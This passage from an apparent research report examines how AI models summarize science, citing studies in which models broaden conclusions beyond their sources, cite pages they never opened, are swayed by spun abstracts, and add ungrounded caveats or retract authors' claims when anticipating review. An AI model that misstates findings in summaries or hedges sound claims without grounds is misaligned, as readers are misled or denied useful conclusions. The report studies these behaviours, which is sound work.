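| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

*Difference from laypeople's ratings of generic conclusions, in points on a five-point scale.*

Researchers in these fields may therefore write a generic without realising how broadly the public will take it. Peters and colleagues attribute the narrower reading to expertise in the particular field, since scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. That inference is weak because the group of other scientists was smaller than planned, and its ratings of reach were still 0.23 points below the laypeople's, a gap not much smaller than the psychologists' 0.32.

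The past tense was a poor substitute for a scope limit, because laypeople still treated past-tense conclusions as broad. When a conclusion changed from generic to past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings of its reach by about half a point more than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues therefore doubt that telling scientists to write in the past tense will stop the public from overgeneralizing. The two models lowered their ratings even less than laypeople did, if at all.

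Models tend to rate scientific conclusions as broad and credible. Peters and colleagues don't treat these ratings as evidence of beliefs, but they suggest that this pattern in the models' responses may help explain why models use so many generics when they summarize research. In *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026) also found more generics in argumentative essays by models than in essays by people.

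But a model's ratings of sentences may not predict what it writes, so testers need to examine its writing. In the same survey, the researchers asked which of four wordings would best report that a treatment had worked. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent of people. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did, even though it had given generics a broader rating than ChatGPT-5 did.

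The ratings also can't show whether the models or the experts were right, because nobody had established how far each conclusion applies. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings, which is a reasonable basis for rating the sentence about statins highly, since many trials support it. Another of the 18 sentences, that "parental phubbing" happens when parents ignore their children because of their phones, is closer to a definition than a finding. And 50 responses from one model are more like 50 answers from one person than a survey of 50 people. They show fairly precisely how that model behaved in its default settings, but little about other models.

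### Shorthand or bias

Some philosophers think scientists have good reasons to use generics. Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, argues that a sentence of the form "Ks are F" means that F is one of the properties that make K a useful category for research in a particular field. On his account, the sentence isn't about how many Ks are F, and fields differ in what they require of a category.

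Physicists may expect all members of a category to behave alike in the same circumstances, so "Sound waves carry gravitational mass" covers every sound wave. By contrast, the psychology paper "Americans overestimate social class mobility" compares Americans' average estimate with the true figure. Its title can be true of the average even if many Americans guess correctly or too low.

On this view, generics let experts convey a lot of information in few words and show which categories their field considers worth studying. They also let experts agree on a broad fact before knowing the details. Physicists can accept that sound waves carry mass while still working out under what conditions. Replacing the generic with "all" or "70 per cent" would force them to claim more precision than they have.

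Lemeire concedes that generics have two drawbacks. Outsiders don't know a field's conventions and may take the sentence about Americans to mean that most Americans are wrong. Generics also encourage researchers to take a category for granted. He cites a study which found that 94 per cent of a set of psychology papers had sampled only Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations, although many papers in the field draw conclusions about "people".

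Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists generalize automatically. They want training to counteract this "generalization bias" because they think reporting rules alone won't be enough. They base their case on existing findings from across the cognitive sciences, not on a new experiment on scientists.

The lack of a link between sample size and the use of generics fits the charge of bias and Lemeire's account equally well. If a generic isn't about how many people show an effect, authors have no reason to reserve it for large samples. Ordinary style advice, which favours short, active sentences, would also produce generics in studies of any size.

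In the 2026 survey, psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished generic from past-tense versions more sharply than laypeople did. This is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the charitable view, in which experts read generics as if the limits were already there, because they would then rate the two versions about equally. These researchers seem to distrust a form that is common in their own journals. Peters and colleagues suggest several reasons scientists might still write generics, including lack of space, an unconscious bias, and a failure to foresee how outsiders will read them, but the survey data aren't enough to choose between these reasons.

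Researchers also haven't settled how much harm the grammar itself does. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, review studies that cast doubt on whether generics cause people to overgeneralize. If readers would have drawn the same broad conclusion from another wording, changing the tense or adding "some" will not help them much, and they need to know who was in the study.

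An AI adviser can act before this dispute is settled, because most of its users are outsiders, and even Lemeire expects outsiders to misread generics.

### Stating limits, and whether readers mind

In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) recommend that every primary research article include a COG statement, which identifies and justifies the populations to which the authors expect the finding to apply. These include populations of situations and test materials as well as people. Without such a statement, readers are left to assume the broadest possible generalization.

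In such a statement, the dulaglutide investigators might write that they expect similar results only in patients of the ages and weights they studied, at the same doses and over the same 26 weeks. Writing it would also be a modest test of the two explanations for generics. Authors who used "youths" as shorthand could easily name the group they meant, while authors who generalized without thinking would have to look for a reason for doing so. But the statement belongs in the discussion section, and many people read only the title and abstract, so limits that matter to a decision need to be in the main claim.

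Scientists and press officers may worry that stating limits will lose them attention or trust. The evidence on attention is fairly reassuring. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, 55 per cent of releases reached the news whether or not the researchers had set out to correct the wording. For statements about causation, the figures were 53 per cent with the researchers' suggestion and 56 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bott and colleagues, in which caveats made readers think the researchers were less confident but did not make the story less interesting.

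Writers may also lose little by dropping a bold title. In *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?*, 144 people attending lectures on evidence-based medicine or critical evaluation read abstracts with different kinds of title. Those who saw a title stating the conclusion were no more confident in the finding than the others. All the participants were learning to criticise studies, though, so other readers might respond differently.

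Readers' trust depends on the kind of qualification. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, hedges lowered credibility, though they cite work by Steijaert and colleagues in which signs of uncertainty improved trust. Lower credibility is sometimes appropriate, since readers ought to believe a weakly supported claim less, but it is a problem when a writer hedges a well-supported claim out of habit. Participants particularly disliked "might", and one objected that a scientist "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Most participants (64 per cent) preferred "this study suggests", which at least shows where the claim comes from. The past tense came second with 16 per cent, although one participant thought it made a treatment sound as if it had stopped working.

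Cautious wording can also win approval while readers still take away the stronger claim. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* reports that causally ambiguous wording can make psychology researchers rate a study's quality and policy relevance more highly. It also cites work by Haber and colleagues in which at least half of the reviewers thought each of the words "associate", "link" and "predict" suggested causation. A writer who replaces "wine causes cancer" with "wine is linked to cancer" has followed the usual advice, but many readers will still conclude that they should drink less. Adding that the study can't show whether wine caused the cancer makes that limit much harder to miss.

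## Faithful to the source or supported by the evidence

A tester can judge an AI model's summary by either of two standards. *Fidelity* is agreement with the summarized text. *Warrant* is support from the evidence itself, regardless of how the text interprets that evidence. Sumner's group measured fidelity when it compared press releases with journal articles.

A summary can be faithful to its source without being supported by the evidence. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a trial in which 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer took one of two drugs, here called A and B. The trial mainly measured how long each drug held the cancer back. The rate of progression on A was 0.92 times the rate on B, with a margin of error from 0.74 to 1.14. The true rate on A may therefore have been anywhere from 26% lower than the rate on B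 to 14% higher. The investigators nevertheless concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B. A model that repeats this conclusion summarizes the abstract faithfully but makes a claim that the data don't support.

A summary can also be unfaithful to its source but supported by the wider evidence. Suppose investigators report that one statin prevented heart attacks in their patients, and a model writes "Statins reduce heart attacks". This is unfaithful because the trial tested only one drug, but many other trials support the claim. The word "safe" in Llama's summary of the dulaglutide trial is neither faithful to the source nor supported by the evidence.

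### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the fidelity of AI summaries on a large scale. They took 200 abstracts, the 25 most recent at the end of 2023 from each of four leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four multidisciplinary journals, such as *Nature*. They added 100 full articles on clinical studies from the medical journals. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles. The older models were in wide use in January 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025, so the results are now dated.

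Two coders checked every text for generic statements, results in the present tense, and recommendations. Models introduced all three. One abstract stated that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. In another, the researchers said their findings had implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

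The fullest comparison between models uses the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that stressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
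| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

*Texts with at least one broad conclusion, out of 100. A dash means there was no such test.*

Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries by the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries still drew broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5's result was almost identical (p = 0.047), but Peters and Chin-Yee list it among the six models that overgeneralized. By their stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis, it should not be on that list. The safest reading is that ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were much worse than the rest, and that Claude 2 hardly broadened claims.

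The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek drew broad conclusions far more often than the experts did (odds ratio 4.85, confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

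In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they grow faster than the chance does. If 30 per cent of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the figure for the models would be about 68 per cent, a little over twice as many. The comparison also left out Claude, and specialists writing for other doctors are probably more careful than most people who summarize research.

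*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. Many chatbot websites don't let users change this setting, but developers who build their own tools usually can.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (an odds ratio of 1.90, with a margin of error from 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test that explanation. The request may instead have led to longer summaries, which would give a model more chances to write a broad sentence, and one such sentence counts against the whole summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, drew fewer broad conclusions when the prompt asked for accuracy.

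### Whether the abstract is a fair yardstick

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a commentary on the study, Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee chose too narrow a standard. He says scientists write abstracts to be brief and defensible but interpret their results much more freely in the discussion section, and readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. If testers treat every step beyond the abstract's wording as an error, they can't tell an exaggeration from an ordinary inference. In his view, the study measures how closely summaries follow the source text and doesn't show that models distort the evidence.

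Peters and Chin-Yee concede much of this. They did not assess whether the conclusions were warranted, and they accept that some generics are warranted. They defend their standard only for users who ask for a summary and nothing else.

The objection is strongest for changes of tense. In one study, researchers wrote that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers, compared with nonsurgical care, in adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed "was" to "is" but kept the patients and the comparison. Few readers would act differently on the two versions, yet the change counts as an overgeneralization, just like DeepSeek's summary of a study on a procedure for blocked leg arteries. In that study, the researchers concluded that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional options, and DeepSeek described it as "safe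 and effective". This change could affect a patient's decision, because surgeons can perform an operation successfully without it helping the patient.

The published counts don't show how many cases resemble each of the two examples. For the four older models, under every prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion where the abstract had none equals the number that moved from past to present tense. So all of those summaries seem to have changed the tense. Many probably changed more than that, since shifts to generics were even more common, but some may have been as harmless as the sentence about surgery.

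It is also unclear whether the past tense makes the public more cautious. Respondents in the survey by Peters and colleagues judged conclusions to apply less broadly when they were written in the past tense, but Peters and colleagues cite an earlier study by Clelland and Haigh that found no such difference among laypeople.

Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same broadening. He calls the test anecdotal, and one paper is too few to show whether newer models have improved.

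### Tests of 2026 models

A better answer to Grawitch comes from a test that ignores tense and checks whether a claim fits its source documents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent collected supporting passages from the cited documents, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A third model then compared the conclusion with both sets of passages and scored it from 1 (a fair account) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

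A score of 3 or more meant that a claim was materially stronger or broader than the documents allowed. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions with such scores was 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, about 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. One report, for example, stated that AI models of a common design need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting (learning the quirks of their training data). The cited papers showed only that some of these models had cost less to train in particular comparisons, and that they could be more prone to overfitting when data were scarce.

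These percentages may be too high. When a person scored a sample of 73 claims, they agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The ranking of systems is more reliable than the exact rates, because the same judge scored every system. The test is also weak evidence about medicine in particular, since many of the questions concerned technical subjects such as AI research.

The systems often cited pages they had not opened. Luna opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were typically extracts of about 600 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write their reports again under different conditions.

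| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions to match claims to evidence | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

*Share of conclusions materially stronger or broader than the cited documents allow.*

Instructions helped most when the model had the full text. A model can't restore a limit that is missing from its input, and a search extract may leave out the paragraph where the researchers stated it. The reports written from full documents were longer but contained slightly fewer conclusions. In the example that Singha Roy and colleagues give, the main message stayed the same but the wording was less absolute.

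Even with the full text available, a model may omit something from its answer that it can work out when asked. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six current systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol replied that this had "substantially" been studied. But the paper it cited used much more of each person's history and tested other privacy settings, so Sol extended the paper's findings to a case its researchers never examined.

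On 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers, the systems claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one main respect. Of those claims, 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the systems check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. A system that rejected every claim would also pass that test, but on a larger set of constructed questions the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

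Better models may not solve this. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was still open, but their ordinary answers fell further short of stating plainly when it was.

### When the abstract is the problem

All these tests depend on the source being sound, or at least on its full text containing the right limits. Many users and models have only an abstract to work from, and abstracts are often less cautious than Grawitch suggests. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals contained a broad conclusion. A model could summarize most of the multidisciplinary abstracts faithfully and still make a sweeping claim.

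Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly the authors stated their main result in each section of thousands of articles from eight journals. In six journals, including those on healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the claim was weaker in the discussion than in the abstract. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in both. Grawitch's argument assumes the opposite of this weakening, at least for the main result.

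The evidence is limited, because all eight journals belong to one publisher and Thelwall used one model's ratings without checking them against people's. He argues that a model's reading is the relevant one, since models pass the findings on to users. But he did not test whether models that see only abstracts give more confident answers. That is a reasonable prediction, and models can often read only the abstract because of paywalls and copyright.

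In medicine, *spin* means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three main types. Researchers may report results selectively, for instance by leaving out a measure on which the treatment failed, draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support, or extrapolate without justification, for example to patients unlike those in the trial. Audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis have found spin in 47 to 71 per cent of abstracts, depending on the medical field.

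Being faithful to the source doesn't prevent any of this. Yet developers often use abstracts as the reference answers in datasets for scientific summarization, as *Less is More* (2026) points out. A system can therefore score well by repeating the authors' exaggerations.

### How spin affects models

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of spin on 22 models. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no significant benefit on any main measure but the authors had praised it anyway. An earlier research team had rewritten each abstract without the spin, at nearly the same length, and had shown both kinds to cancer doctors and researchers. In the breast cancer example, the rewritten version concludes that treatment A "was not more effective" than B. (Strictly, the trial did not show that A was more effective, which is a weaker claim, since the margin of error leaves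 room for a real benefit.)

The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Spin raised the experts' ratings by 0.71 points on average and the models' ratings by 3.38. The increase was larger for all 22 models than for the experts. Some of the models' increase is reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes contain different results as well as different wording. The breast cancer version restores a measure left out of the original, along with the death rates (35.4 per cent on A and 33.5 per cent on B). But the experts had read the same pairs of abstracts and changed their ratings far less.

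When asked to identify spin, the models were right 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97 per cent of the time. But even the models that were good at spotting spin rated treatments higher when the abstracts were spun. Zyskind found much the same with newer systems, which overstated findings in their answers but rejected most of those overstatements in a separate check.

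Spin also carried over into plain-language explanations. Yun and colleagues had the models explain each abstract for a ten-year-old, then had three of the models rate the treatments from these explanations alone. Treatments from spun abstracts scored between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher, depending on which model did the rating. No human readers took part, so the size of the effect on patients is unknown.

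Telling a model whether an abstract contained spin cut the gap in ratings between spun and neutral abstracts from 3.38 to 1.94 points. When the label came from the model's own earlier judgment, which was sometimes wrong, the gap was 2.59. The gap was smallest, at 1.14, when a single prompt had the model first decide whether there was spin and then rate the treatment. GPT-4o Mini, for example, had given a screening method 7 points after reading the spun abstract and 3 after the neutral one. With the combined prompt, it gave 4 and 2.

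The results were weaker in a second test, on 150 abstracts about orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity. Spin raised ratings by 1.99 points, a model's own labels made no difference, and the combined prompt helped less than in the first test. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions for this test and may have left some of the spin in. The 22 models are also old now, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that spin affected models' ratings even though they could detect it.

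### When the evidence makes no sense

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, went beyond spin, which distorts real results, and gave models evidence that no doctor would accept. They started with 203 questions about whether a treatment raises or lowers some outcome, each with reports of the randomized trials needed to answer it. They then replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance, which produced 809 altered cases. A model might read trial reports in which patients with high blood pressure did well on heroin. The nine models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

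The models often chose "uncertain" for the altered treatments when they didn't have the trial reports, but with the reports they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, as if the treatment were real. A prompt that urged scepticism helped only a little, and the altered treatments still raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model.

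Some models wrote out their reasoning, which sometimes showed a problem that the answer did not address. Given a trial of SIM cards, one model wrote that the term might mean a flat and possibly absorbable material. For toxic substances, up to 80 per cent of the responses gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Mo and colleagues looked inside one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to see how this happens. They trained a simple classifier to tell medical treatments from ordinary objects using the numbers that represent each word inside the model. At the first mention of a toaster in the altered trial reports, these numbers still resembled those for an object. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently classified the toaster as a treatment. This did not happen when the researchers scattered the word through unrelated medical sentences. This is a case study of one word in one model, but it fits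 the models' answers and suggests that what a model is reading can override what it learned about toasters in training.

The four kinds of replacement call for different responses. Accepting the evidence is reasonable when the replacement is a made-up word, because made-up words look just like the names of new drugs, and an adviser that rejected every unfamiliar name would be useless for recent research. When the replacement is heroin or a SIM card, an adviser has strong grounds to doubt the documents, and a faithful answer with no warning could do harm. Mo and colleagues decline to prescribe how models should respond in every such case, though they think current models lean too far towards fidelity to the source.

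### A summary, a verdict or advice

Which standard applies depends on what the user asks for. A summary should give a paper's findings and conclusions as published, even if the adviser doubts them. An adviser that silently corrected the breast cancer paper would mislead a student writing a critique of it. But the adviser should attribute the claim. "The investigators concluded that A was at least as effective as B" is true even if A was less effective. Because many readers will take that sentence as an endorsement, the adviser should then say that the difference in progression was small enough to be due to chance. The same approach works for impossible evidence: an adviser can report what a document claims about heroin and add that the claim is implausible and that acting on it would be dangerous.

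A user who asks whether A is better than B wants a verdict, and the evidence has to support it. Being faithful to one abstract is neither necessary nor enough for that. The adviser should read the full paper if it can, look for other trials and answer from all of them, even if its answer is broader or narrower than the paper's own conclusion. If it can get only the abstract, it should tell the user, because the rest of the paper may contain the results that matter most.

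Personal advice must also be supported by evidence, but the claim it makes is about the user. Suppose a woman whose cancer has progressed on tamoxifen asks which drug to take. She resembles the patients in the trial, so the adviser can tell her that the trial gives no clear reason to expect longer control of the disease from A than from B. Other differences, such as side effects and how she would take each drug, therefore matter more to her choice. None of this advice is in the paper's conclusion, so it would fail a test of fidelity to the source.

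Requests are often less clear than these. A patient who pastes in an abstract and asks what it means may want a summary, a verdict or advice, and may not distinguish between them. The adviser can first report the paper's conclusion, attributing it to the paper, and then give its own view of the evidence in a separate sentence, so that the patient can see which claims come from the paper and which from the adviser, and can question either.

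## Useful limits and needless caveats

An adviser that avoids overgeneralizing can still fail its users by adding uninformative qualifications. For example, the dulaglutide investigators' conclusion can be shortened to "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes". A writer who finds that too bold could qualify it in at least three ways.

| Qualification | Rewritten sentence |
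|---|---|
| Hedge | Dulaglutide may improve blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes. |
| Scope limit | In patients aged 10 to 17, dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks, compared with placebo. |
| Ungrounded qualification | Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes, although this does not by itself establish that it works in every clinical setting. |

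A simple test of a qualification is whether it would change what a reader does. The scope limit shows the father of the eight-year-old that his daughter is younger than anyone in the trial, which gives him a reason to ask her doctor about age and dose. The word "may" shows him only that the writer has doubts, and it casts the same doubt on the drug for a fifteen-year-old, for whom the evidence is good.

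The third version gives him nothing to act on. The investigators never claimed that dulaglutide works in every clinical setting, and the caveat doesn't name a setting where it might fail. In about as many words, the writer could have added that 51 per cent of patients on dulaglutide got their glycated haemoglobin below 7 per cent, compared with 14 per cent on placebo. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes* gives both figures.

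Hedges have a proper use. The linguist Ken Hyland, in *Writing without conviction?* (1996), describes them as a way for scientists to state claims precisely and cautiously, and to allow for possible opposition. "Acetaminophen in pregnancy may raise the risk of ADHD" is better than "Acetaminophen in pregnancy raises the risk of ADHD" because nobody has shown that the drug is the cause. A pregnant woman with a high fever could reasonably act differently depending on which version she read.

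Whether a caveat is well founded depends on what the adviser has read. If an adviser has read only the trial's abstract, writing that dulaglutide might work less well in patients with some other illness is a guess. If the adviser has also read a study showing this, the same caveat is well founded, and the adviser should name the illness and the study.

American company law has a similar test for what a reader needs to know. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a shareholder complained that two companies had left important facts out of a document asking shareholders to approve a deal between them. An appeals court had held that companies must disclose any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too broad and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider the fact "important in deciding how to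 vote", even if it would not change the vote. The Court warned that with a lower threshold, managers afraid of being sued might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

The Court's wording improves on the simple test. A warning about thyroid cancer matters to a family even if they choose dulaglutide anyway, because they would want to weigh it. An adviser often knows who is asking, so it can also be more selective than a company, which has to write for all its shareholders at once.

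### Caveats that nobody asked for

Language models may also write too defensively when they expect criticism. Liao, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026). They define defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a claim when the material given to the writer provides no reason to do so. They considered whether the model does this to correct authors who claimed too much or to answer a reviewer it expects.

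The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that no chatbot had helped write them. The paragraphs compared the work with earlier research, stated its contributions, analysed results or discussed what they meant. The researchers gave each paragraph, along with its location in the paper, to twelve models, eight of them successive GPT versions, and asked them to revise it so that it would hold up under peer review.

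Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared each rewrite with the original without knowing who had written it. It counted three kinds of sentence as ungrounded qualifications:

- The sentence says what the results do not show, as in "these gains do not by themselves establish".
- It raises a limitation or an alternative explanation that is missing from the source.
- It restricts a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

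DeepSeek also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded how the rewrites changed each one. A claim counted as softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or confined it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the rewrite denied that the authors had shown it. To check the sentence counts, the researchers planted sentences of known types in the paragraphs. DeepSeek flagged 97 per cent of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the other sentences. Its counts of retractions are less reliable, because other models often disagreed about which claims a rewrite had retracted.

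| Measure | Authors' originals | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| The same, in paragraphs analysing results | 0.04 | 1.30 | 0.08 |
| Claims softened | – | 38% | 12% |
| Claims retracted | – | 7.9% | 0.4% |

GPT-6 Astra added about one ungrounded qualification for every 106 words, compared with about one for every 2,000 from Claude Opus 5.5. Astra also retracted 38 claims, while Opus retracted two. Ungrounded qualifications increased gradually over the GPT series, from almost none in GPT-4o to about one for every 345 words in GPT-5.5, but only Astra retracted claims often.

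The comparison isn't quite fair, because Astra ran with a high reasoning setting in this test and Opus ran without extended thinking. But in a later test with extended thinking on, Opus still added only 0.11 per 100 words in response to a similar request, compared with 0.72 for Astra.

The models also wrote paragraphs from scratch, using a sheet that listed a paper's methods and results but not its interpretations. The prompt didn't mention review. Astra again added the most ungrounded qualifications, with at least one in every discussion paragraph, so it adds them even when it hasn't been shown an author's bold claim.

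### What triggers them

Liao and colleagues then varied the request. When they asked only for polishing, no model added more qualifications than the authors' originals contained, even when the prompt mentioned a submission to a leading conference. Requests to check the claims had a large effect on the GPT models.

| Request | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
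| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

*Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. The polishing figures come from a separate run with a shorter prompt.*

Asking the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, making even GPT-4o and Opus add qualifications. Asking them to maximize the paper's chance of acceptance had much less effect, although the stakes were the same. So the models seem to respond more to the prospect of criticism than to the importance of the outcome.

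Actual criticism had an even larger effect. When each model reviewed its own paragraph and then revised it to meet the review, Astra retracted 25 per cent of the authors' claims in the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol 18 per cent and Opus 1 per cent. In one revision, the claim that a network "has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim" that it does. After three rounds the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Opus had a different fault in the later rounds, adding material of its own, including citations to work published after the paper.

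The accuracy request matters most for advisers, because developers often include a similar one in their instructions. Older models drew broad conclusions more often when Peters and Chin-Yee told them to avoid inaccuracies, whereas Astra responds by adding caveats. The instruction doesn't identify which claims are inaccurate.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, addresses part of this habit. It suggests telling the model to avoid "X, not Y" contrasts that bring in "an unprompted alternative".

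### Corrections and clutter

A model given only one paragraph can't check whether the rest of the paper supports a claim. Two PhD students independently read the full papers to find out whether Astra's caution was justified. They judged 58 claims from the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. DeepSeek had marked 46 of these claims as retracted. The students didn't know which model had written the rewrites.

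The two students were stricter than DeepSeek about what counts as a retraction, and agreed on only 18. Eight of these concerned claims that the paper overstated or contradicted, and eight concerned the paper's explanations of its results. None concerned a claim that both students thought the paper supported. They considered 13 of the 18 retractions warranted and one unnecessary. On the other four, they disagreed or gave another verdict.

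One warranted retraction concerned ALTI, a method for finding which parts of a text influence a model's output. Its developers had attributed a result on datasets of short sentences to such data being simpler to interpret. Astra objected that the comparisons didn't separate length from other differences between the datasets, and the full paper doesn't separate them either. Astra was wrong, however, about a paper on plain-language summaries. The paper concluded that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplified more than others, and its readability scores confirmed this, but Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

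So the retractions mostly look like real corrections. But the sample was mostly claims Astra had retracted, so it can't show how many overstated claims Astra didn't retract.

The added qualifications did worse. The students judged 60 of them, 36 from Astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Opus. Both students considered 36 of the 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. The 36 redundant ones came from more than one model. They were true but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the claim was already limited.

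Nothing in the paragraph supported the 16 warranted qualifications, but the full paper did, which shows that an ungrounded caveat can turn out to be right. A model that raises standard objections to every study will sometimes identify a real weakness, but the reader can't tell which objections are warranted.

Whether a caveat is redundant also depends on the reader. These computer science students were judging papers in their own field, and they knew that a result on two datasets may not hold on a third. Someone reading about a medical trial for the first time may not know that 26 weeks of data can't show what happens after five years. An adviser should therefore be more reluctant to drop a specific limit for a layperson than for a specialist. Phrases such as "in the evaluated settings" help neither reader because they don't identify the settings.

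### AI reviewers like caveats more than people do

Liao and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score paragraphs from 1 to 10. Astra's rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than its polished versions, and 1.84 points higher for soundness. The reviewers complained more often that these rewrites were too cautious, but even the ones they complained about scored higher on average than the polished versions.

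To isolate the effect of ungrounded caveats, the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only those caveats from 144 rewrites by four models. The overall score fell by 0.82 points on average and soundness by 1.12. Part of the drop may come from lost content, since scores fell more where the deletions were longer. But the score still fell by 0.41 where Grok removed less than 15 per cent of the words.

The reviewers had some excuse, because they were told to judge whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, and a narrower claim is easier to match. They also hadn't read the papers, so they couldn't know which caveats were redundant. Such scores are risky because developers use them to decide which answers a model should learn from. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that training a small image-describing model on an AI judge's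 preferences raised the number of hedges about 2.3-fold.

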